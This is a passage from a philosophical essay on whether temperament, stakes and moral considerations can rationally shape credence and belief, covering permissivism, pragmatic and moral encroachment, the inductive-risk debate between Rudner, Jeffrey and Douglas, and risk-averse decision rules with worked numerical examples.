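Pettigrew says that discovering they owe their attitudes to the environment they grew up in can lead people to abandon them. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen described such a discovery in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study and came to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford in his time mostly accepted the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He was fairly sure that he would have rejected it had he gone to Harvard, even though his choice of university had no bearing on whether the distinction was sound.

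If Cohen keeps his belief, it seems he must think he was lucky in his choice of university. The title of Adam Elga's unpublished paper, "Lucky to Be Rational", expresses this awkwardness well. The same problem arises for someone who learns that her prior comes from her temperament.

Katia Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that a person must lose confidence in a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason, meaning reason that doesn't rest on the belief itself, to think she is mistaken. She rejects the stricter demand that people give up any belief they can't independently show to be reliable. Nobody can show this for perception or reasoning as a whole, so the demand would leave us with hardly any beliefs.

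Suppose a juror with a credence of 0.9 in the defendant's guilt discovers that she is harsh because her father was a policeman. If she also learns that jurors with her background who were 90% confident of guilt have been right only 70% of the time, she has independent evidence that her confidence is too high. She should lower it, as both permissivists and defenders of uniqueness can agree.

They differ when there is no such record. Suppose a juror with a credence of 0.75 learns only that a more trusting upbringing would have given her a prior of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and so a credence of 0.43 on the same evidence. Schoenfield answers that if both credences are rational, learning this gives her no reason to suspect that she has reasoned badly. Her upbringing determined which rational standards she has, and by those standards 0.75 is still right.

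A defender of uniqueness must hold that at least one of the two upbringings leads to an irrational credence. If the juror has no independent reason to trust her own upbringing more than the other, she should take seriously the possibility that her credence is the irrational one. If she thought each credence equally likely to be rational, she might move to the average, about 0.59. Vavova's principle obliges her to do this only if she has some reason to think that the other upbringing would have served her at least as well, and the mere fact that she could have been brought up differently doesn't give her one.

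The two sides answer differently because they disagree about whether temperament can affect rational credences without changing the evidence. Nathan Ballantyne and E. J. Coffman argue in *Uniqueness, Evidence, and Rationality* that anyone who accepts uniqueness must hold that whatever fixes a person's rational attitudes does so only by fixing her evidence, a commitment they consider highly controversial. On the uniqueness view, a curious temperament can rationally lead to different credences because curious people find more evidence, but a bold temperament can't if the evidence stays the same. Permissivists think boldness can make a difference even then, so discovering that one is bold need not reveal a mistake.

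The permissivist's answer removes the worry about being irrational but not the worry about being wrong. If two rational jurors are confident of opposite verdicts, one of them is badly mistaken. Each expects her own standards to be more accurate, but she uses those standards to calculate the expectation, so it gives her no independent reason to trust them. Vavova's principle covers all mistakes, not only irrational ones, so evidence that a certain upbringing tends to produce false beliefs counts against those beliefs even if they are rational. The permissivist's answer also requires the other credence to be rational. *Is Epistemic Permissivism Intuitive* casts doubt on whether the cases permissivists usually cite give their view even initial support, and discusses whether permissivism can still defeat sceptical arguments from the historical contingency of our beliefs.

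Greco and Hedden give an example in which you discover something about your own character. You have seen a fair number of green emeralds, but it seems hasty to conclude that all emeralds are green. Then you learn that for most of your life you were a hasty generaliser who would have drawn that conclusion at once. Greco and Hedden see no reason for you to become bolder now, since you want to know about emeralds, not to judge in character. A permissivist should agree, because any authority temperament has over a person's credences must come from how she weighs evidence now, not from the kind of person she has usually been.

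### Requirements that both sides accept

Greco and Hedden distinguish requirements of coherence, which concern how a person's attitudes fit together, from requirements of reason, which concern how well those attitudes fit the evidence. Someone who ignores a forecast of rain and expects a clear day may be coherent, but she is unreasonable. Nobody in the debate thinks coherence alone determines a single response to the evidence. Most permissivists accept some requirements of reason, since they think the person who ignores the forecast has made a mistake. They deny only that these requirements always leave just one rational response.

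Those who think evidence alone fixes the rational credence and those who think temperament may also shape it can both require credences to obey the laws of probability, match known chances and update by Bayes's rule on all the evidence. Under these rules, enough shared evidence can make the remaining disagreement very small. Neither side can defend a juror who counts a fingerprint but ignores an alibi, whatever her prior.

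## The case that high stakes change what one may believe

The arguments for and against uniqueness mostly leave out the consequences of being wrong. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that these consequences affect what a person knows or may justifiably believe, even when they have no bearing on whether the claim is true. Two people with the same evidence could then rationally differ because one of them has more to lose. Most philosophers who take this view apply it to knowledge and full belief but, for good reasons, not to credences.

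### The bank cases

Keith DeRose introduced the best-known examples in 1992, and Jason Stanley used a version of them in 2005. In Stanley's version, Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday afternoon and plan to stop at the bank to deposit their pay. The queues are long, and Hannah remembers finding the bank open on a recent Saturday, so she considers coming back the next day. In one story it hardly matters when they deposit the money, while in the other they will be in serious trouble if it isn't in their account by Monday. Many philosophers judge that Hannah knows the bank will be open in the first story but not in the second, although her memory is equally good evidence in both.

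DeRose explains this by how the word "know" works. On his view, called contextualism, the standard a person must meet to count as knowing varies with the conversation, much as the height that counts as tall varies. Stanley holds that the word keeps one meaning and that Hannah's own practical situation helps determine whether she knows. Only Stanley's explanation is a form of pragmatic encroachment. Classical invariantists reject both explanations and say that stakes influence our judgments only indirectly, for instance by making us think Hannah is less confident.

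### Whether ordinary speakers follow the stakes

DeRose wrote that the best grounds for contextualism come from how people use "know" in ordinary talk, so it matters whether ordinary people share the philosophers' judgments. Several American studies found that they don't. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues then tested this with 4,504 people at nineteen sites in fifteen countries, translating the stories into fourteen languages.

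Each participant read one of two stories, chosen at random. In both, Bob proposes to come back to the bank on Saturday. His wife says that lots of banks are closed then, and he replies that he knows it will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the low-stakes story, the deposit isn't urgent. In the high-stakes story, the couple have written a very large cheque, which the bank will refuse if their money isn't in by Monday morning. Participants then said whether the deposit was very important, whether Bob's statement that he knows was true, and whether Bob actually knows or only thinks he knows. The last question was meant to identify readers who call a character's claim true because they are taking his point of view.

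About 78% gave the right answer about the importance of the deposit, and Rose and colleagues analysed the answers of those 3,530 people.

| Judgment | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's statement that he knows is true | 85% | 82% |
| Bob actually knows | 63% | 58% |
| Bob actually knows, among those who called his statement true | 71% | 68% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, as small differences often are in a large sample, but the strength of association is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.1 counts as small. Answers to the first question differed significantly at only three sites, in Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan, and answers to the stricter question only in Germany and the United States. Rose and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some epistemologists, the most influential of them American, expected a stakes effect.

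Both stories end by telling the reader that the bank will be open. Some participants may have called Bob's statement true for that reason alone, which would hide an effect of the stakes. The stricter question partly addresses this worry, and the results still count against the switch from knowledge to ignorance that philosophers had predicted.

Other experiments do find an effect. Ángel Pinillos (2012) asked how many times a student must proofread a paper before he knows it has no typos. The median answer was 2 when typos hardly mattered and 5 when they mattered a lot. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found the same pattern after replacing "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", which suggests that people were saying how much checking the student ought to do. Chandra Sripada and Stanley (2012) varied how much it mattered whether a diner's dish contained pine nuts. The stakes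 moved judgments of knowledge by less than one point on a seven-point scale, and Rose and colleagues note that the averages stayed near the neutral midpoint.

*A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, a later study of 17 populations in 11 countries by a team including Machery and Stich, links this split to the kind of question asked. Prompts that fix a character's evidence and ask whether he knows rarely reveal a stakes effect, while prompts that ask how much evidence he would need consistently do. The second result only weakly supports pragmatic encroachment, because everyone agrees that it is sensible to check more carefully when more depends on the answer. *The stakes effect*, which tests for the effect by looking at when speakers take back a claim to know, still calls the data "inconclusive at best", since each competing view has some experimental support.

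### From knowledge to action

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath (2002) argue from a principle rather than from intuitions about bank cases, so the surveys weaken their argument less. The principle is that a person is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for her to prefer, and so to act, as if the claim were true. On a version for knowledge, someone who knows that one of her options would turn out best should take it. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) call this version the Knowledge-Action Link in *Morality Does Not Encroach*.

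Suppose that Hannah knows in both stories that the bank will be open tomorrow. Then she also knows that coming back tomorrow would turn out best, because she would deposit the money in time and avoid the queue. The principle then implies that she should go home in both stories. But in the high-stakes story she plainly should queue, so she doesn't know there that the bank will be open. If she does know it in the low-stakes story, where her evidence is the same, then whether she knows depends on the stakes.

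It would be odd for Hannah to say "I know it will be open, but I'd better queue in case it isn't," and this supports the principle. Stewart Cohen still rejects the principle, because he thinks a person can know a fact that would be a decisive reason for acting without having that fact available as her reason. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, examines a related reply, that Hannah's knowledge does give her a reason to go home, but the stakes defeat that reason and leave the knowledge intact. Defenders of these replies have to explain what knowledge is for, if someone can have it and still not rely on it.

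Fantl and McGrath's view also has an awkward consequence. You know what you had for breakfast, but you would be foolish to bet on it at odds of a billion to one. The principle implies that a stranger could take away that knowledge just by offering you the bet. Weatherson (2024) accepts this and concludes that long odds matter more than high stakes. Someone who may win $1 or lose $500 should be more than 99.8% confident before she bets, although losing $500 won't ruin her.

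### The same credence, but no longer a belief

Suppose that Hannah has a credence of 0.97 that the bank will be open on Saturday. Count the nuisance of queuing today as a loss of 1, and suppose that coming back tomorrow has no cost if the bank is open. If it is shut, she loses 10 in the low-stakes story, for the wasted trip and the delay, and 1,000 in the high-stakes story. The expected losses from coming back are:

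Low stakes: 0.03 × 10 = 0.3

High stakes: 0.03 × 1,000 = 30

So she should go home in the first story and queue in the second. More generally, if L is the loss when the bank is shut, coming back is better only if her credence is above 1 − 1/L, which is 0.9 in the first story and 0.999 in the second. Her credence of 0.97 is above only the first threshold. She may therefore simply believe that the bank will be open and plan her weekend accordingly in the first story but not in the second, though she should be equally confident in both. In either story, she should value at 97p a ticket that pays £1 if the bank opens.

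Hannah can regain her belief in two ways. She could call the bank and hear a recorded message that raises her credence to 0.9995. Or the person waiting for the money could agree to wait another month, which would return Hannah to the low threshold without giving her any new information about the bank.

Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, gives a theory of belief that yields these verdicts. Roughly, a person believes a claim if supposing it true would change none of her preferences among the options that are open to her and that she takes seriously. In the low-stakes story, Hannah already prefers to come back, and supposing that the bank will be open doesn't change that. In the high-stakes story, she prefers to queue, but supposing that the bank will be open would make her prefer to come back, so she doesn't yet believe it. The theory has to leave out options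 that aren't open to her, because imaginary bets would otherwise rule out ordinary beliefs. Weatherson would accept a bet that offered eternal paradise if a statue waved at him and cost a penny if it didn't, but he would decline it if he supposed that statues don't wave. If that bet counted, he wouldn't believe that statues don't wave.

In Weatherson's own example, Harry and Louise hear a passenger say that a train is the slow one that stops at their station. Both should be about 0.9 confident that it is. If the passenger is wrong, Louise will lose only a few minutes, but Harry will miss the start of his daughter's football match. Weatherson agrees with Fantl and McGrath that Louise is justified in believing that the train is theirs and Harry isn't, but he thinks the evidence justifies the same confidence for both. He argues that interests affect whether a given level of confidence amounts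 to a belief, which he regards as a matter for the philosophy of mind.

Ganson, in *Evidentialism and pragmatic constraints on outright belief*, similarly proposes that believing something outright requires at least enough confidence to be willing to act as if it were true in the circumstances. This is a confidence threshold like those that come from the value of truth and error, except that practical losses set its level.

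Temperament can affect belief here through a practical attitude to risk. Suppose that finding the bank closed would be 20 times as bad as queuing, so the threshold for going home is 0.95. Hannah and Sarah both have credence 0.97 that the bank will be open. Hannah goes home, believing that it will be. Sarah gives the bad outcome twice as much weight when she chooses, which raises her threshold to 0.975. She would rather queue, and on Weatherson's theory she doesn't believe that the bank will be open. If both ways of weighing a loss are rational, the couple may rationally differ in full belief because one of them is more cautious, even if they have the same priors.

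Weatherson has since changed his mind about part of this. In *Belief* (2024), he describes a stubborn man who takes the same things for granted however much depends on them. The man really does believe them, so high stakes don't automatically remove a belief, though they do make it irrational to keep.

Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, suggest another way for practical considerations to matter, combining pragmatism with permissivism about full belief. When the evidence permits both believing and suspending judgment, practical reasons can favour one over the other without changing what the evidence permits. This is closer to James's view that the passions may decide only what the intellect has left open. Defenders of uniqueness about full belief will deny that the evidence ever permits both believing and suspending judgment.

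### Moral stakes

Moral encroachment, as Basu defines it, is the view that moral considerations bear on whether a belief is justified. Its moderate form extends the reasoning about the bank to harm done to others. *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment* (Fritz and Jackson 2020) describes a variation on Clifford's shipowner that goes back to Michael Pace. A shipbuilder sends passengers to sea when her evidence makes it only 85% likely that the ship is seaworthy. She acts wrongly, and a supporter of moderate moral encroachment can say that she was also not justified in believing that the ship was seaworthy.

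The radical form concerns wrongs that a belief itself may do, apart from any action it leads to. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a party at an exclusive Washington club when a woman took him for a member of staff and demanded that he fetch her coat. Nearly all the members were white and nearly all the staff were Black, so her statistical evidence was good. In another case, a recovering alcoholic comes home sober with a colleague's wine on his sleeve and sees that his wife thinks he has started drinking again. Basu and Mark Schroeder hold that such beliefs wrong people and that a belief that wrongs someone can't be rational, so the risk of wronging someone raises the standard of evidence. Sarah Moss also defends moral encroachment, but unlike Basu, she resists the idea that moral considerations can affect a belief's standing even when they don't depend on whether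 the belief is true.

That idea makes it hard to exclude bribes. If someone promised to feed a thousand people on condition that you believed the moon was hollow, you would have a moral reason to want the belief, but no better justification for it. Fritz, in *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind*, calls this the central challenge for moral encroachment, whose defenders must explain why the moral considerations they cite differ from bribes. The moderate form has a natural answer. The shipbuilder's passengers are in danger only if her belief is false, so the moral risk depends on the chance of error. If a belief insults someone whether or not it is true, the insult does not depend on that chance.

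Goodsell and Hawthorne doubt that the belief itself wronged Franklin. They imagine a union organiser at a similar club who belongs to the same ethnic group as most of the staff. She assumes from a distinguished member's ethnicity that he is an employee, and introduces herself in the hope of recruiting him. Her belief is as mistaken as the woman's and rests on the same kind of statistics, but it is far from clear that she has wronged him. Most of what was wrong in the original case may have been the demand for the coat.

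### When stakes bear on the credence itself

Almost all defenders of moral encroachment confine it to full belief. Fritz and Jackson argue that this restriction fails because the reasons for applying moral standards to beliefs apply equally to credences. A man insulted by a stranger's belief that he is a waiter would hardly be satisfied to learn that she was only 95% confident. Fritz and Jackson would prefer to reject the radical version of moral encroachment for both belief and credence. Zoë Johnson King and Boris Babic (2020) instead defend moral encroachment on credences. Babic's theory of epistemic risk, in which practical concerns can help to select a prior, suggests how this might work.

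High stakes may also change what a person may believe by changing her evidence. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. If Hannah knows in the low-stakes story that the bank will be open, then that fact is part of her evidence, and its probability given her evidence is 1. If high stakes remove the knowledge, they remove the fact from her evidence, and its probability may fall to 0.97. Weatherson's recent view has a similar result, because he now thinks that evidence also depends on a person's interests, though not in the same way as knowledge. The weak point of the argument from knowledge is the initial probability of 1, since few people would say that Hannah should ever have been certain about a bank's opening hours.

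The view that stakes can change credences is also hard to reconcile with the laws of probability. Suppose a visitor to the club knows that 19 of the 20 Black men present are staff and the other is a member, but can't tell which one is the member. If morality required her credence that each man is staff to be no higher than 0.8, her credences would imply an expected total of at most 16 staff, though she knows there are 19. Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that even a small moral effect on credences conflicts with widely accepted rules of this kind. The visitor's full beliefs don't have this problem, because she can suspend judgment about each man while believing that 19 are staff, just as one can decline to believe of any particular lottery ticket that it will lose.

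Full belief is also more flexible than credence because it allows suspension of judgment. A person can stop believing that the bank will be open without starting to believe that it will be shut. But if she lowers her credence that it will be open from 0.97 to 0.9, she must raise her credence that it will be shut from 0.03 to 0.1. She has learned nothing about the bank, and judged by her original credence, the new one has lower expected accuracy. The thought of a large loss can lower someone's confidence by frightening her into doubting her memory, but every side can accept that this happens without calling it rational.

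### Calling something safe

The surveyor who inspects Clifford's ship might have a credence of 0.97 that it is sound. If an overhaul counts as a loss of 1, and losing the ship with everyone aboard as a loss of 1,000, the threshold for belief is again 0.999, so she may not simply believe that the ship is sound or let the owner plan on that basis. She may not believe that it is unsound either, since her credence in that is only 0.03. A clerk in a distant port who has read her report and shares her credence may believe that the ship is sound, because he is only drawing up a list of expected arrivals and far less depends on whether he is right.

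If the owner sells twice as many tickets, the loss grows to about 2,000 and the threshold rises to 0.9995, but the hull is no weaker. If a surveyor raised her credence in a wreck from 0.03 to 0.3 because so many people would drown, she would be treating the number of passengers as evidence about the hull. So a refusal to call something safe is a poor guide to how probable the speaker thinks disaster is, and a high probability of safety is not always enough to justify calling it safe.

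Stakes can also be high on both sides. Suppose the ship carries medicine to a town with an epidemic, so that a needless overhaul would kill people as surely as a wreck would. If stakes affected credence, the danger of sailing in a rotten ship would lower the surveyor's credence that the ship is sound, and the danger of delaying a sound ship would raise it. She can't do both, but she can keep her credence at 0.97, believe neither that the ship is safe nor that it is unsafe, and compare the two losses.

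## The case that caution belongs in decisions and not in credences

The surveyor of Clifford's ship could keep her credence in its soundness at 0.97 and still recommend an overhaul. According to the separation view, a credence always expresses only how likely something is, while a person's values, including her fear of disaster, affect what she decides to do. On this view, it is a mistake to raise one's credence in a disaster because it would be terrible.

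Much of the argument about the separation view took place in the philosophy of science, over whether a scientist can say how well the evidence supports a hypothesis without judging how bad it would be to be wrong.

### Rudner's argument

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) argues that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, which is part of their work as scientists. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.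 He thought the usual arguments for the presence of values in science were weak. Scientists must decide that science is worth doing and choose which problems to study, but a critic can reply that these decisions come before the scientific work. Scientists also have prejudices, but good ones try to suppress them.

This is the reasoning behind the threshold for belief, with practical losses setting its level. A defender of the separation view can accept it and say that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let others decide whether it is high enough. Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that determining that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgment.

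### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued against Rudner that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all.

Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine, and the result makes it 0.99 probable that the batch contains no active virus. Whether this is good enough depends on who will get the vaccine, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. If throwing away a good batch is a loss of 1, infecting a pet monkey a loss of 20 and infecting a child a loss of 10,000, then throwing the batch away has an expected loss of 0.99, while using it has an expected loss of 0.2 for a monkey and 100 for a child. The vet should use the batch and the physician should not, so a scientist who only accepted or rejected the hypothesis would mislead one of them. If the scientist adopted the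 strictest standard, the vet would discard vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Laws of nature are even less suited to acceptance, because people rely on them in countless decisions with different stakes. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give everyone the same probability and let them apply their own values.

Acting on a hypothesis doesn't require treating it as certain, though people often think it does. Jeffrey argued that someone who skates on a frozen lake is betting that the ice will hold. She can't adjust the stakes to her confidence, as she could if she were betting money on the thickness of the ice. But if her credence that the ice will hold is 0.8, and a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, she should skate, and she can do so while remaining 20% confident that she will get wet.

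The separation view allows boldness for the same reason. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defends inquiry even though he is not sure it can lead to knowledge. Jeffrey read this as an argument about expected value. With his figures, inquiry is rational even if its probability of success is as low as 0.001. He thought that faith of this kind is a commitment to a line of action and doesn't require believing that the action will succeed. So a hopeful person can take the risk and keep her low credence, like the climber at the chasm.

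Jeffrey answered Rudner's last point by saying that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. He admitted that the point was weighty, and that there was no satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. His account also doesn't resemble ordinary science, since a textbook on electrodynamics states Maxwell's equations without giving their probability. His reply is more convincing for credences than for published reports. Someone can be 70% confident of rain without accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence, just as she can prefer tea to coffee without accepting a theory of her tastes. But announcing a probability is an action, and values can affect when and how she does it.

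### Judgments made before the report

The philosopher Heather Douglas objects that Jeffrey's scientist makes value judgments long before she has a probability to report. The main example in Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) is a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have since re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least twice and reached different counts. In 1990, seven pathologists reviewed them at the request of the paper industry and settled disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulations after this review.

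If a pathologist calls every borderline slide harmless, dioxin will look safer than it may be, which could harm the public, while calling them all cancerous may burden industry with needless regulation. Douglas argues that a pathologist has to consider which mistake would be worse, since the evidence doesn't settle these slides. Hiding the doses from pathologists would not solve the problem, because higher doses cause other liver damage that they can recognise.

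Choosing a level of statistical significance raises the same issue. A strict level means fewer false alarms but more missed effects, and a laxer one does the reverse. With 50 rats at each dose, a study can't detect a 1% increase in cancer, so finding no significant effect at a low dose doesn't show that the dose is safe. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

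A supporter of Jeffrey can reply that the pathologists should report their uncertainty about each slide. Suppose 10 of 50 rats have clear tumours and another 10 have borderline slides. Calling all the borderline slides harmless gives a tumour rate of 20%, and calling them all cancerous gives 40%. If each borderline slide has a 0.5 chance of being cancerous, the expected rate is 30%, and users of the study can see how far the rate might be from that without anyone having to decide which mistake would be worse.

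Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives two reasons for doubting this solution. The first is that often nobody can estimate the uncertainty well. Studies of disease in human populations, for instance, rely on death certificates, which are especially unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. The second is Rudner's point that someone must judge whether an estimate of uncertainty is itself reliable enough. She says that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics have not addressed this point, but Jeffrey did, briefly. His answer is at least adequate for someone who only needs a credence. That person can be unsure about the estimates, average over the possibilities and arrive at a credence without deciding that any estimate is good enough to accept.

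The practical objection is stronger, because no real study records every doubt. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that scientists can meet Jeffrey's ideal where their methods add little further uncertainty and where people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate their reports. Dioxin research doesn't look like such a case. But a regulator who knows that a pathologist counted borderline slides as harmless can allow for this when he forms his own credence. The pathologist's values have then influenced the evidence, but the regulator still has no reason to raise or lower his credence because cancer is terrible. Douglas herself denies that values can be evidence. She thinks they should help decide how much evidence is enough, but she objects to anyone seeing a tumour because they want to.

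Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), she revises his assumption about how scientists must communicate their results, and appeals to the difference between private and public decisions. Advisers often can't just report their credences. Suppose an adviser has to describe a flood as "likely" or "very likely", with the line between them at 0.9, and her opinion is a range from 0.85 to 0.95. Either phrase may mislead, so she has reason to consider which misunderstanding would do more damage. Her values then affect her choice of words without changing her opinion about the flood.

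Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others who endorse Rudner's conclusion have not refuted Jeffrey. *Individual values and inductive risk* uses Bayesian models of belief to defend Jeffrey's reply. Both sides may be right about different things, since scientists who publish and advise probably can't avoid value judgments, but a person who only wants to know how confident to be can avoid the ones Rudner described.

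### Declining a venture with the same credence

If caution could only affect decisions by making bad outcomes seem more probable, the separation view would leave little room for cautious people. It leaves a good deal. Suppose that a venture pays 10 with a probability of 0.95 and loses 100 with a probability of 0.05, and that declining pays 0. The expected value of accepting is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

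so a risk-neutral person accepts. She would decline only if the probability of the loss were above 10/110, or about 9%.

One way for a cautious person to decline is to care more about the loss. If losing 100 is more than 19 times as bad for her as gaining 10 is good, the expected value of accepting is below 0 and she should stay out. Another way is to follow Lara Buchak's risk-sensitive rule, which she set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Ordinary expected value can be calculated by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvement multiplied by the probability of getting it. Here that is −100 + 0.95 × 110, which is again 4.5. Buchak's rule puts a function of the probability, r(p), in place of the probability itself:

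value = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

The function r expresses how much a person cares about improvements that she isn't certain to get. If r(p) = p, she is risk-neutral. If r(p) = p², she is risk-averse, because every chance short of certainty counts for less than its probability. Since 0.95² is 0.9025, the venture is worth

−100 + 0.9025 × 110 = −0.725

and she declines. The square has a simple interpretation. She values the venture at the average result she would get if she tried it twice and had to keep the worse outcome.

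The risk-neutral person and the risk-averse person agree that the probability of losing is 0.05. If it fell to 0.04, both would accept, since the risk-averse person's limit is about 0.047. So we can infer little about someone's credence from a refusal unless we also know her attitude to risk.

### When the probability is unknown

In the venture, both people know the probability of failure. Often the evidence is too thin to support a single figure. Economists call the dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion, and Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and the rest black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For someone who just wants the better chance of winning, the first choice implies that black is less probable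 than red and the second that it is more probable, so no single credence in black fits both.

Both choices make sense for someone who has a range of credences and judges each bet by her lowest credence that it will win. Her credences in black range from 0 to 2/3, so she prefers to bet on red, which has a known probability of 1/3. She also prefers "black or yellow", which has a known probability of 2/3, to "red or yellow", for which her lowest credence is 1/3.

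Suppose a person thinks the venture's probability of failure is between 1% and 20%, and her best estimate is 5%. The venture's expected value is 8.9 if the probability is 1% and −12 if it is 20%. If she judges by the worst probability in the range, she declines, although she would accept if she relied on her best estimate. The best estimate matters to the example because someone who took the middle of the range would have a credence of 10.5% and would decline without being cautious.

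Jeffrey was suspicious of rules like Wald's Maximin, which chooses between statistical methods by their expected losses. Wald had shown that, under some weak conditions, a person who follows Maximin acts as if she were maximising expected value with the least favourable prior. He compared her situation to a game against an opponent who wants her to lose. Jeffrey objected that nature has no interest in what people want, and that two people with opposite interests would each have to act as if the world were arranged to hurt them. Wald defended the rule on the grounds that acting this way is perhaps not unreasonable, since nobody knows what nature will do. Jeffrey conceded that extreme caution might be appropriate in some situations, but said that nobody had explained which ones.

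His objection would be decisive against someone who believed the least favourable prior, but it has less force against someone who only acts on it. The person who declined the venture will also decline the opposite bet, which pays 100 if the venture fails and loses 10 if it succeeds. The least favourable probability of failure for this bet is 1%, which gives it an expected value of −8.9. If she really thought the venture had a 20% chance of failing, she would take this bet, because its expected value would be 12. She has no settled view that things will go badly, and she avoids both gambles because she can't tell which is the good one.

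### Counting caution twice

The strongest practical argument for the separation view is that people who put caution into their credences tend to put it into their decisions too. Suppose the evidence makes the probability that the venture fails 0.03. A person whose attitude to risk is r(p) = p² values the venture at about 3.5, so she should accept. Now suppose the size of the loss frightens her into raising her credence in failure to 0.06 before she applies her rule.

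| Credence in failure | Value to a risk-neutral person | Value to a risk-averse person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.06 | 3.4 | −2.8 |

With either kind of caution alone, she would not have declined. With both, she counts the same fear of losing 100 twice and turns down a venture that she would accept by her own standards of caution.

The problem is worse when one person sets the probability and another makes the decision. Suppose the laboratory testing the polio vaccine reports a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.99 to be safe. The physician would have rejected the batch at either probability. But the vet now calculates an expected loss of 1 from using it and 0.95 from throwing it away, so he throws away a batch that he would otherwise have used. He can't correct for the laboratory's caution unless he knows about it.

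Putting all one's caution into a credence and then being risk-neutral can work for a single decision. But a credence has to serve for every decision that depends on it, and in some of them the cautious thing is to assume that the disaster won't happen. A risk-neutral person with a credence of 0.0975 in failure values the original venture at −0.725, exactly as the risk-averse person with a credence of 0.05 does. But the risk-neutral person would also take the opposite bet, which she values at 0.725, while the risk-averse person values it at about −9.7 and would refuse it. By inflating her credence to avoid one gamble, the risk-neutral person ends up accepting another that is bad on the evidence.

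A person can make the same mistake with a range of credences. If her range runs from 1% to 20% and she judges her options by the worst credence in it, she counts her caution once when the range is that wide because her evidence is thin, but twice when she stretched it to 20% because she was afraid.

It is less clear that an epistemic risk attitude leads to double counting. In Pettigrew's theory, a cautious person who distinguishes only success and failure starts with a credence of 0.5 in each because she wants to avoid being very inaccurate. She would do the same if failure did no harm, so she hasn't counted the loss twice. In practice the two kinds of caution can still add up. With little evidence, her prior makes failure look far more probable than 5%, and her decision rule then makes her even less willing to take the risk. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether her prior was rational,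 which the double-counting objection doesn't settle.

### Whether risk-weighted choices are rational

The venture example relies partly on Buchak's rule, which many decision theorists think is irrational. Buchak argues that a person may reasonably care about how an option's possible results are spread out, for example how bad the worst one is, as well as their average. Critics reply that this leads to strange behaviour over a series of choices.

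Suppose the risk-averse person could take 100 independent ventures like the first, each with a 0.05 chance of failing. She would decline any one of them on its own, but as a package they have an average gain of 450 and a less than 3% chance of losing money overall. By her own rule, the package is worth more than 300. So what she should do seems to depend on whether she considers the ventures one at a time or together. She can reply that she should consider together all the choices she expects to face, but then she will be close to risk-neutral about small, frequent gambles, and her caution will matter mainly for rare, large ones.

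Her rule can also give her a reason to avoid free information. Suppose that a venture has a 0.04 chance of failing, so that she values it at about 1.4 and intends to accept. Someone offers her a free test that flags 30% of such ventures. A flagged venture has a 0.05 chance of failing, and an unflagged one has a chance of about 0.036. If hers were flagged, she would decline, because 0.05 is just above her limit. If she took the test, she would therefore have a 0.025 chance of losing 100, a 0.3 chance of getting nothing and a 0.675 chance of gaining 10. Her rule values that prospect at

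−100 + 0.975² × 100 + 0.675² × 10 = −0.4

which is less than 1.4. She would rather not take the test. The risk-neutral person has no such problem, since she would accept the venture whatever the test showed and loses nothing by looking.

Buchak accepts that risk-averse people can sometimes rationally refuse free evidence. Her critics take this as a sign that her decision rule is flawed. It is also awkward for the separation view, because a person's practical caution then influences what evidence she has, and so her credences. But her caution still doesn't influence how she should interpret the evidence if she gets it.

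The separation view doesn't depend on Buchak's rule. If only maximizing expected utility is rational, a cautious person can still decline the venture because losing 100 would ruin her, but not merely because she dislikes gambling with money she can afford to lose. Judging an option by its lowest expected utility across a range of credences faces similar objections about series of choices, and a strict Bayesian will insist on a single credence. The fewer decision rules are rational, the more of her caution a person has to justify by what she stands to lose.

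### Values in the credence itself

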